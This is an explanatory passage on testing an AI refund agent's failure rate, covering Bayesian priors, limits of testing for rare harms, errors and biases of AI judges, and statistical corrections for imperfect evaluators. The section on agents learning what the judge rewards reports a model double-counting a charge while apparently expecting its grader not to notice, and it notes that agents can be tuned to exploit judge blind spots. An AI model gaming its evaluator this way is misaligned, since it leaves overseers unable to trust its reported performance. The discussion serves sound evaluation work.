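A small shop might have time to test 150 requests. If all 150 are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.0%, which is too high. The shop may also have general evidence, such as a vendor's record of 20 failures in 2,000 requests at similar shops. It can combine the two using Bayesian statistics. The shop first describes its beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then updates the prior with its own results.

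The beta distribution is convenient here because its two parameters act like counts of failures and successes. If the shop trusted the vendor's record as much as its own cases, it would start with 20 failures and 1,980 successes. Other shops differ from this one, so it might count each of their cases as a tenth of a local case and start with 2 failures and 198 successes. The shop's own 150 cases without a failure raise the successes to 348. The resulting distribution gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below about 1.4%.

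The 1.4% bound is tighter than the 2.0% bound, though only the 1.4% is a statement about the shop's beliefs. To bring the bound below 1%, the shop would need 274 clean local cases with this prior and 299 without it. The prior carries as much evidence as 200 cases but saves only 25, because a record that averages 1% is weak evidence for a rate below 1%.

The discount should be justified, ideally with data on how much failure rates differ between shops. A prior of 2 failures in 200 implies that nine shops in ten have rates between about 0.2% and 2.4%. If the vendor can show that rates at 30 shops vary about that much, a weight of 200 is reasonable. If some shops have rates of 5%, the weight should be lower. The shops also have to use the same version of the agent as the new one and have similar policies, tools and mixes of requests.

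Usually nobody has such data. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, identify two possible errors in arguing from past products to a new one. The sample of past products may be unrepresentative, and the new product may not belong to the same population. They found no convincing measure of similarity for software, so how far to discount the past record was a matter of judgement. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about the next case. For someone who starts with no opinion about a method, n successes in n attempts give an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. A vendor whose agent met the 1% limit at all eight previous customers would have a 90% chance of meeting it at the ninth.

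A discount can also fail to protect the shop when the outside record is very good. Suppose the vendor reports 2 failures in 2,000 requests. Discounting by the same factor of ten gives 0.2 failures in 200, and this prior alone puts the upper bound at about 0.5%, so the shop would meet its limit without testing any requests. This happens because the discount reduces the number of failures along with the number of cases, and a prior with 0.2 failures places most of its weight on rates very close to zero. The shop should calculate the bound from the prior alone before testing. If that bound is already below the limit, the decision rests on the vendor's record. The shop should also report the bound from its local cases alone, and abandon the prior if the local failure rate is clearly higher than the vendor's.

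### Harm too rare to test for

Some harms are so serious that the retailer would accept them at most once in a million actions. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 3 million actions without such a harm. At 2,000 requests a week, that would take 29 years, and the retailer would replace the agent many times in that period.

Littlewood and Strigini made the general argument about software in aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. The requirement for civil aircraft, for example, was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked what a period without failures tells someone who starts with no opinion about the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

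t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a test with no failures, the chance of getting through another period of the same length without one is therefore one half. By the same reasoning, after 10,000 clean refunds, the chance that the next 10,000 will all be clean is only one half. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion hours without a failure has to observe a billion failure-free hours first, or believe before testing that the software is that good.

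Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the need for long testing. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of test data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Common faults appear early. The rare ones that remain take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. Each repair may also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini also examined other grounds for confidence, including good development methods, mathematical proofs and the use of several independently written programs. They concluded that combining these would only slightly raise the level of reliability that can be proved.

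Littlewood and Strigini (2011) discuss opposite responses to the paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Many readers took it to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can gather. Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults, while others use the paper to defend certification based on good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini answer that a dispute over which practices make accidents rarer is itself about probabilities. They accept that faster computers now allow far longer simulated tests, but say this leaves doubt about whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct. The retailer could simulate 3 million refunds, but the result would be worthless if a flaw in the simulation hid one failure in a million.

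Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The comparison uses the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Bishop (2016), in a mailing-list reply titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are much more common, so about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. He pointed out that seat belts and air bags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. His argument holds only if crashes in driverless cars are no more deadly than other crashes.

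The retailer can use the same idea if a severe harm requires two things to go wrong. The agent can expose another customer's records only if it tries to open them and the access control fails. If the agent made no such attempt in 2,995 test requests, the retailer could conclude that it tries less than once in 1,000 requests. If the access control then blocked 2,995 staged attempts, the retailer could conclude that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. Multiplying these bounds gives less than one exposure in a million requests, after about 6,000 trials instead of 3 million. The confidence drops to about 90%, since either bound could be wrong.

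The multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent, which they may not be. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. A malformed customer number, for example, might both lead the agent to the wrong record and cause the access control to fail.

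Conservative Bayesian inference is a more formal reply to the RAND study. Zhao and colleagues object to ordinary priors because an assessor rarely knows enough to specify a whole distribution. Choosing a convenient curve adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the result when a test produces few or no failures. The prior with a fifth of a failure is an example. In their method, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.2%". The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

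If the test is clean, the worst case puts 80% of the belief at exactly 0.2% and the other 20% just above the limit of 1%. After n clean requests, the probability that the agent meets the limit is at least

0.8 × 0.998^n / (0.8 × 0.998^n + 0.2 × 0.99^n).

This reaches 95% at 194 requests. The retailer would need only 93 if it were 90% confident at the start, but 366 if it were 50% confident. The ordinary test needs 299, so weak prior knowledge, treated cautiously, does not reduce the number needed.

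The method has limits. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that high initial confidence could make the required testing feasible, but that the tests have to use the same version of the software as the claim. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene, and which can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. They find that if the log counts failures without recording which kind they were, even a deliberately conservative analysis can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The retailer should therefore record whether each failure was a wrong payment, a wrong refusal or something worse.

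Zhao and colleagues concede that some targets will remain too strict to verify. Suppose the retailer were 90% confident that its agent causes a severe harm at most once in ten million actions, and wanted to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. It would still need about 830,000 actions without a severe harm, or eight years of requests. If it were 95% confident at the start, it would need no such actions, but its case would rest entirely on the reasons for that confidence, such as an expert's check of an access control simple enough to verify completely.

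## Errors and inconsistency in AI evaluators

The sample sizes above assume that every verdict is correct. At $5 a verdict, having people judge a 2,000-case test costs $10,000, so the retailer may want an AI judge to do most of it. An AI judge also makes mistakes, some of which vary randomly from run to run while others recur every time.

### How an AI judge works

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) defines a judge as one language model combined with one prompt that contains the criteria. The judge outputs a verdict, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and an explanation. By this definition, changing the prompt creates a different judge, even if the model stays the same.

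The retailer's prompt would contain the refund policy and the written criteria for a failure. For each case, a program would add the agent's record, which includes the customer's message, the files the agent opened, its decision and its reply. The judge would then return its explanation and a verdict in a fixed format, so that another program can count the verdicts. The judge can use only the facts it receives, so the retailer should also supply the relevant facts from its own systems. For example, if the agent never opened the warehouse file, its record wouldn't show that the parcel came back.

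Some judges assess one output at a time, as the retailer's would. Others compare two outputs and choose the better one, and much of the research concerns these comparisons. This research shows what kinds of error to expect, but the retailer has to measure how often its own judge makes them on refunds.

### Random variation between runs

The flip rate is the share of repeated verdicts on one item that differ from the most common verdict. It measures random variation but does not detect a steady bias. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the judge reviews that refusal ten times. If the judge flags it seven times and passes it three times, the flip rate is 30%. If the judge passes it all ten times, the flip rate is zero, although every verdict is wrong.

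Much of the variation comes from the temperature setting. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and a program then picks one. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If "acceptable" has a probability of 60% and "unacceptable" 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "acceptable" to 69%. At zero, the program always picks the most probable word, so the same input should always produce the same verdict.

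In practice, rounding and server load still cause some variation, as they do for agents. The rounded result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which may change when a server processes several customers' requests together. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable words the evaluator picks, and one different word early in its explanation can lead to a different verdict.

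*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation in two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared two answers to each of 29 tasks, repeating every comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, because a minority of tasks caused most of the variation. One reasoning task had a flip rate of 56%; a rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. In ten runs at temperature zero, the mean fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

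Yagubyan also calculated how many votes it takes to recover the majority verdict of all 50 runs. A single vote matched that verdict 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% agreement took 11 votes on average, but even 50 were too few for the tasks with high flip rates.

These flip rates may be higher than the retailer would see on refunds, because Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, which makes the choice harder than most refund decisions. The order of the answers also changed at random between runs, so some flips reflect a preference for one position. Both judges are older models from a single provider, and other models may vary more or less. The 50-run verdict is only the judge's own most common answer, so the result of eleven votes can match it and still be wrong.

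The wording of the prompt can also change the verdict. When Yagubyan replaced the prompt with an equivalent one, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The retailer should therefore settle on a prompt before the final test and keep it unchanged throughout.

### Steady bias

A judge can be highly consistent and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges at temperature zero. They showed the judges pairs of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with its own earlier verdicts, where 1 is perfect, yet favoured one position by about 69% to 31%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and favoured one position by about 63% to 37%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias. Norman and colleagues switched off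 the separate reasoning stage in the models that had one, so those models may behave differently in normal use.

An AI judge that reviews one refund at a time can't be biased towards the first of two answers, but it can have other biases. It might pass any refusal that quotes the refund policy, even when the quoted clause doesn't apply. Repeating the test won't reveal this, so the retailer has to compare the judge's verdicts with people's.

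The usual measure in such comparisons, the share of cases on which the judge and people agree, can be misleading. If the agent fails on 1% of refunds, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect adjudicator 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the judge that approves everything, observed and chance agreement are both 99%, so κ is zero. In the study by Norman and colleagues, judges that agreed with people on about 85% of comparisons in MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversations, had a κ of about 0.48. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 85% excludes comparisons that people called a tie.

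A judge's results on one benchmark may also not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by κ on MT-Bench, where the labels reflect people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where they reflect objective correctness. The retailer therefore can't use a general ranking to choose a judge, just as it can't use one to choose an agent.

AI judges can also be biased towards scoring too strictly or too leniently. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), whose hypotheses and methods were fixed before data collection, twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. The judges' scores still correlated about equally well with the human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56, because a constant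 difference in strictness doesn't affect correlation.

Each judge gave reproducible scores after one or two attempts. Sunkavalli concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The human scores are an imperfect standard because they came from online correction services with undocumented markers, but the 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on those scores.

Strictness does the most damage when scores are converted to a pass or a fail. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed on their human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. A strict judge could likewise lead the retailer to reject a good agent, and a lenient one could hide a bad agent's failures. The retailer can correct its estimate if it measures these errors on cases that people have also judged. A biased judge can still help it compare two versions of the agent if the bias affects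 both equally.

One source of bias is easier to reduce. When a judge scores several criteria in a single response, its overall impression can affect every score. In a smaller follow-up experiment, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each criterion separately, which roughly halved this effect. The retailer could likewise ask separately whether the decision was right, whether the amount was right and whether the reply was accurate.

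### Changes between model versions

A judge's strictness can change when its developer releases a new version. Sunkavalli had five pairs of older and newer models score the same essays, and the average score shifted in all five. The average fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and rose by 125 between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. A school that changed judges between two terms could mistake either shift for a change in its students' writing. All the models ran on one cloud platform, and some of the shift may have come from the platform's software.

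A platform may also stop serving an old version of a model, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during the study. Sunkavalli had to leave it out of the English half. The retailer should record the exact version of its judge and complete each test with that version. It also has to revalidate the judge after any update.

### What voting can and cannot correct

Voting means running the judge several times on the same case and taking the majority verdict. Suppose each verdict on a case has a 0.8 probability of being right, independently of the others. Five votes give the right answer when at least three are right, which has a probability of

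10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94.

If each verdict instead has a 0.6 probability of being wrong, the same formula gives a 0.68 probability that the majority is wrong.

| Votes | Majority right, if each vote is right with probability 0.8 | Majority wrong, if each vote is wrong with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% |
| 11 | 99% | 75% |
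| 51 | more than 99.9% | 93% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of an AI judge removes random errors but makes consistent ones more certain. Real tests produce both kinds of error. Suppose a test includes 100 real failures, and the judge flags 80 of them with probability 0.8 on each run and the other 20 with probability 0.4. A single run would find about 72 failures, and a majority vote over five runs would find about 82. With an unlimited number of runs, the vote would find exactly 80 and miss the same 20 every time.

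Repeated verdicts also help identify cases that need human review. The retailer could run the judge three times on each case and send any case with a split vote to an adjudicator. If the judge has a 60% chance of being wrong about a case on each run, the vote will split and the case will go to the adjudicator 72% of the time. But if that chance is 98%, all three verdicts will be wrong 94% of the time. The retailer can find these errors only if people also check some of the unanimous cases.

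### Errors that several judges share

The retailer could ask several models to vote in the hope that their biases cancel out. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers. On 400 comparisons, the models averaged 92% accuracy, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

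The three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, by the formula used earlier for linked customer requests. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Weaker models made different mistakes from the strong ones, but adding them didn't always help. Six leading models and five small ones counted as 3.8 independent judges, and their majority vote was right on 91.5% of comparisons, while a majority vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right on 93.3%. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the majority vote of those three was right on only 68%, below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

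Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence can also produce false confidence. If ten judges each review the same 300 refunds, the retailer has 300 cases, not 3,000. Hossain and colleagues found that, in samples of 100 comparisons from one category, counting votes separately made a statistically insignificant difference appear significant 28% of the time.

Panels of AI judges make verdicts somewhat more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), panels of three models were 2% to 15% less inconsistent than their best member. Having copies of one model debate the verdict mostly reduced consistency. A cheaper method, in which a judge wrote its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair of answers, cut the judge's inconsistency by 16%, slightly more than the panels did.

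Some shared errors may come from the criteria rather than the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Its possible explanations include similar training, overly literal reading, unwritten conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not separate them. If the retailer's employees always allow two extra days after a public holiday but the policy doesn't mention it, every judge may count that allowance as a failure. The retailer can fix this by adding the rule to the policy.

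### Errors that the judge shares with the agent

When an organisation relies on an AI judge to decide whether to grant an agent authority, the judge's most dangerous mistakes are the ones the agent also makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's benchmark answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it had given the same answer itself. The overstatement was greater for models from the judge's own provider. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models.

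Suppose the retailer's policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, but both the agent and the judge count from the date of purchase. The agent will refuse some valid claims, and the judge will mark those refusals as correct. If the agent fails on 2% of requests and this mistake accounts for half of its failures, the measured failure rate will be 1%. The judge may still be right on 99% of all requests, so the organisation can't detect the shared mistake from the judge's overall accuracy.

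Choosing a judge from another developer may reduce the errors it shares with the agent, but won't reliably remove them. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It probably helps more to give the judge information that the agent lacked, such as the delivery date calculated by a program or the outcome of a later appeal. The cases used to check the judge should include real failures by this agent, because invented ones may not contain the mistakes that the two models share.

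### Agents that learn what the judge rewards

An agent can also learn to exploit a judge's errors. Developers often use judges' verdicts to train models, and this training reinforces whatever the judge approves, including failures it misses. The verdicts may be least dependable when the outputs are alike, as they often are in training. Feng and colleagues reversed the order of pairs of answers and counted how often the verdict failed to reverse too. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, this happened in 7.2% of pairs when the answers came from models of varying ability, but in 25.0% when one model had written both.

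The retailer can cause the same problem without training anything, by adjusting the agent until the judge finds few failures. For example, a new version might add a confident explanation that quotes the policy. If the judge then missed half of the failures, an unchanged true failure rate of 1.5% would appear as 0.75%.

In the expense audit, Claude Opus 5 double-counted a charge, and internal signs suggested that it expected the grader not to care. This shows that a model can act on assumptions about its evaluator, but not how often a refund agent would do so. The retailer can show the judge only the agent's actions, its reply and the facts, without the agent's own justification. For the final test, the retailer should use an evaluator that wasn't used to tune the agent, ideally with people judging at least a random sample of cases.

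### Checks by program

A program can decide some questions without a judge. It can compare the refund with the price of the order, confirm that the payment went to the right customer and check that the warehouse recorded a return. It gives the same answer every time, and a persuasive explanation can't influence it. The program should check the payment system's records rather than the agent's report of what it did.

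GitHub, which hosts software projects, has applied this idea to agents that operate ordinary programs through the screen. An agent may reach the same result by different routes, so a test that expects fixed steps will fail some successful runs. In *Validating agentic behavior when "correct" isn't deterministic* (Mittal and Sharma, 2026), the method has four steps:

1. It records between two and ten successful runs as sequences of screens and actions.
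2. It merges screens that mean the same thing. Image comparison settles the clear cases and a language model settles the rest.
3. It finds the essential states, which are those that every recorded route to success passes through. A search-results page may be essential, while a loading screen that appears in only some runs is not.
4. It passes a new run if the essential states appear in the right order, whatever happens between them.

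In tests on a code editor extension, this method distinguished successful runs from failed ones with 100% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the agent's own reports. The post doesn't give the number of test runs, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. The method was much worse at telling whether the software or the agent caused a failure, with an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of 52.2%.

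For a refund, the essential states might be finding the order, confirming the return and sending the payment. An agent that paid twice, or emailed the customer's address to a stranger, could still pass through all of them. Mittal and Sharma acknowledge that their method can't yet detect a state that lasts too long or learn from examples of failure. With so few recorded runs, it may also treat a coincidence as essential, such as a menu that every run happened to open. The retailer would need separate checks for forbidden actions, such as a second payment on one order.

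Programs also can't apply criteria that nobody has turned into exact rules. A program can confirm that a coat came back on day 20, but it can't determine whether a mark on the sleeve is ordinary wear. In METR's study of AI-written code, for example, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed automated tests. The retailer should therefore use programs to check facts such as return dates, and leave judgements such as the condition of a coat to the AI judge or a person.

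### Disagreement between people

Human evaluators are inconsistent too, so mistakes alone are a poor reason to reject an AI judge. Feng and colleagues asked 20 graduate-level students to compare pairs of answers to 50 questions. They presented each pair in both orders, giving each order to different students, and the verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were lower, at 7.2% and 25.0%, but ten of the 13 AI judges in the study were less consistent than the students on the harder pairs. The comparison favours the models, because each model's verdicts were checked against its own, while the students' were checked against other students'.

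Trained people who share clear criteria can do much better. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters. The raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. On one set, the best AI judge's scores differed less from the human scores than the two raters' scores typically differed from each other, but on the other three sets they differed more.

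The retailer can make a similar comparison by having two adjudicators and the judge assess the same cases independently. If the judge agrees with each adjudicator about as often as the adjudicators agree with each other, its disagreements alone are not a reason to reject it. The retailer should compare them separately on the cases that either adjudicator called a failure, because almost any evaluator will do well on the many easy refunds.

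The adjudicators' disagreements also show whether the criteria are clear enough for the test. If they disagree on 3% of ordinary requests, the agent's failure rate could be above or below the 1% limit depending on who judges it. Before the retailer spends more on testing, it should find the clauses that cause the disagreements, rewrite them and have both adjudicators judge new cases.

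## Drawing a conclusion from an imperfect evaluator

An AI judge whose verdicts vary from run to run can still support a valid conclusion about the agent. If the retailer knows the judge's detection rate (the share of real failures it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of acceptable decisions it flags), it can use the share of refunds the judge flags to estimate the share that really failed. This works only if the retailer measures both rates with the same model, prompt and number of votes that it uses in the test, and if the rates hold for the test cases.

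Random variation in the verdicts needs no separate correction, because the two rates already include it. If the judge flags one wrong refusal seven times in ten and another nine times in ten, its detection rate for the pair is 80%. But changing the procedure changes the rate. In the earlier voting example, the judge flagged 72% of failures in a single run and 82% by a majority of five. Suppose the retailer measured the detection rate with five votes but ran the judge only once per case in the test. If the agent failed on 1.1% of requests and there were no false alarms, the judge would flag 0.79% of requests. Dividing by 0.82 would give 0.97%, so the agent would wrongly appear to meet the 1% limit.

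### Correcting the observed rate

Let q be the agent's true failure rate, d the judge's detection rate and a its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share d of the failures and a share a of everything else, so the share of all cases that it flags is

r = dq + a(1 − q) = a + (d − a)q.

Solving for q gives

q = (r − a)/(d − a).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The earlier formula for employees who miss failures, q = r/d, is the special case in which they raise no false alarms.

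Suppose the retailer's judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful requests. If the agent fails on 1% of requests, the judge flags 0.9% of all requests correctly and 4.95% wrongly, or 5.85% in total. The raw figure is almost six times the agent's true failure rate. A judge that misses many failures and raises few false alarms makes the agent look better than it is.

When a judge's scores are biased, judging more cases makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false findings. For many numerical measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly, so high agreement is no reason to skip correcting for the judge's errors.

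Anyone who copies the formula from a paper should check which outcome it counts as positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy, so its "sensitivity" is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and its "specificity" is the share of incorrect ones that the judge rejects. By these definitions, the retailer's judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. If the judge flagged 12% of cases, someone who mistook these figures for a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would calculate a failure rate of 2.4% instead of the correct 8.2%.

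### A threshold that allows for the judge's errors

The corrected rate is only an estimate, and the retailer needs a rule for passing or failing the agent. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test with four steps:

1. The retailer starts from the null hypothesis that the agent's failure rate is at or above the tolerable rate t. The agent passes only if the evidence is strong enough to reject this.
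2. People and the judge both label a calibration set. The retailer estimates d from the n₁ cases that people call failures, and a from the n₀ cases that they call acceptable.
3. The retailer calculates the share of cases that the judge would flag if the agent were exactly at the limit, which is r₀ = a + (d − a)t.
4. The judge labels N further cases. The agent passes if the share it flags is below a threshold c, which is lower than r₀ to allow for chance.

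For a 5% risk of passing an agent at the limit, the threshold is

c = r₀ − 1.645 √[ r₀(1 − r₀)/N + t²d(1 − d)/n₁ + (1 − t)²a(1 − a)/n₀ ].

The three terms under the root are variances that reflect chance in the N judged cases, the estimated detection rate and the estimated false-alarm rate. A small calibration set increases the second and third terms, which lowers the threshold and makes the test harder to pass.

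Feng and colleagues prove that the risk of wrongly passing an agent is at most 5% plus an error of order 1/√N + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀, which shrinks as the three samples grow. With 50 failures in the calibration set, one of these terms is about 0.14, and the theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies it, so the risk could exceed 5%. The proof also assumes that cases are independent draws from the same source, that people's labels are correct, and that the judge flags failures more often than acceptable cases.

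Calibration can go wrong by chance even when these assumptions hold. In one of the paper's examples, a small model classified messages as offensive or not and got 41% wrong, against a tolerance of 30%. One calibration set of 25 messages put the judge's false-alarm rate at 53%, so the test attributed too many flags to false alarms and wrongly passed the classifier. Another set of 25 put the rate at zero, and the test correctly failed the classifier. People had found only three errors in that second set, so a test based on their labels alone would have passed the classifier.

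### The refund test

The retailer tolerates a failure rate of 1%. Its judge labels 10,000 requests, and the calibration set contains 50 failures and 500 acceptable decisions. The judge flags 45 of the 50 failures, a detection rate of 90%. The table compares false-alarm rates of 5% (25 of the 500 acceptable decisions) and 0.2% (one of the 500).

| | False alarms 5% | False alarms 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
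| Share flagged if the agent fails 1% of the time | 5.85% | 1.10% |
| Threshold for passing | 4.2% | 0.72% |
| Share flagged if the agent fails 0.2% of the time | 5.17% | 0.38% |
| Share flagged if the agent never fails | 5.00% | 0.20% |

At a 5% false alarm rate, the judge would flag 5% of a perfect agent's decisions. This is above the 4.2% threshold, so no agent can be expected to pass. A perfect agent could pass only if the calibration set contained unusually many false alarms, which would raise the threshold. That would happen about one time in five.

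The cause is uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, which accounts for 94% of the variance in the formula. If the retailer knew both error rates exactly, the threshold would be about 5.5% and a perfect agent would pass 98% of the time. Feng and colleagues call this loss from estimating the judge's error rates the "oracle gap". The retailer would need about 7,500 acceptable cases in the calibration set to give a perfect agent an 80% chance of passing. At $5 a verdict, these would cost $37,500, while the 299-case human test, which a perfect agent always passes, costs $1,495.

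With a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the test works much better. An agent that fails 0.2% of the time would have about 0.38% of its decisions flagged, well below the 0.72% threshold.

That calculation relies on a single false alarm, and the normal approximation behind the formula is weak at such small counts. A result of one in 500 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from almost zero to about 1.1%. Having few failures in the calibration set can cause a larger problem. If the set contained only five, and the judge had a true detection rate of 70% and raised no false alarms, it would flag all five about 17% of the time. The estimated detection rate would then be exactly 100%. The test would pass an agent at the 1% limit about 16% of the time, not 5%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest exact binomial limits instead.

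One such calculation doesn't need the false-alarm rate. The retailer can count every flag as a real failure, which can only make the agent look worse. With 38 flags in 10,000 cases, the true flag rate is at most 0.52%. With 45 of 50 failures detected, the detection rate is at least 78%. Each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so dividing the first by the second gives a failure rate of at most 0.67% with at least 95% confidence. The method is useless when the false-alarm rate is 5%, because it would count all the false alarms as failures.

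### When human labels alone are better

An organisation that has to pay people to label a calibration set could use the same labels to test the agent directly. Feng and colleagues work out when the judge makes the better use of them. For large samples, their test is more likely than a human-only test to pass a good agent if

(d − a)² > [ t²d(1 − d)/q + (1 − t)²a(1 − a)/(1 − q) ] / [ q(1 − q) ].

With a tolerance of 25% and a true failure rate of 15%, a judge that detects 90% of failures improves on human labels if its false-alarm rate is 5%, but not if it is 10%. The rarer failures are, the more accurate the judge must be to improve on human labels. For a refund agent that fails 0.2% of the time, a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate falls far short.

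At a false-alarm rate of 0.2% the comparison is closer. The condition still favours human labels, but it uses a normal approximation that overstates the strength of the human-only test when failures are this rare. If people judged 550 random cases, the test could allow one failure, and an agent that fails 0.2% of the time would pass about 70% of the time. The judge-based test, with its 550 calibration cases, would pass the same agent more than 99% of the time. However, 50 of those 550 cases have to be failures. If the retailer looked for them by sampling the agent's own decisions at random, it would have to check about 25,000.

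Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about estimating a failure rate rather than testing it against a limit. If the judge is right equally often on correct and incorrect responses, 90% accuracy helps only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a failure rate of 1%, by their formula, the judge must be right on more than 99% of both kinds. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough to improve on human labels, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether a judge helps depends on the task as well as the model.

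An organisation can narrow the oracle gap by carefully choosing the mix of cases it labels for calibration. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten acceptable cases and ten failures, then choosing the mix that gives the shortest interval. For the judge with a 5% false-alarm rate, their rule gives about 11 acceptable cases for each failure, close to the retailer's 500 acceptable cases and 50 failures. The variance formula favours an even larger share of acceptable cases.

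Feng and colleagues also try restricting the judge's error rates to a range the organisation already believes they fall in, such as a detection rate above 80%. This helps most when the calibration set has fewer than 50 cases. But if the true rate lies outside the range, the test may pass bad agents more often than intended.

### People check the judge's verdicts

The retailer can avoid most of these difficulties by having people check every case the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. Checking the flagged cases removes the false alarms, and the sample shows how many failures the judge misses. This method needs no earlier estimate of either error rate.

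Suppose the agent fails on 0.2% of requests and the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable decisions. In 10,000 requests, the agent fails 20 times. The judge flags 18 of these failures and 499 acceptable decisions, for a total of 517 cases. People confirm the 18 failures. They also check 600 of the 9,483 unflagged cases and find no failures.

- The 18 confirmed failures imply that at most 0.28% of all requests are failures that the judge catches.
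- The 600 clean cases imply a failure rate of at most 0.61% among unflagged requests, or 0.58% of all requests.

The agent's failure rate is therefore at most about 0.87%, with at least 95% confidence, so the agent meets the limit. With the corrected threshold, even a perfect agent would not be expected to pass on this judge's verdicts.

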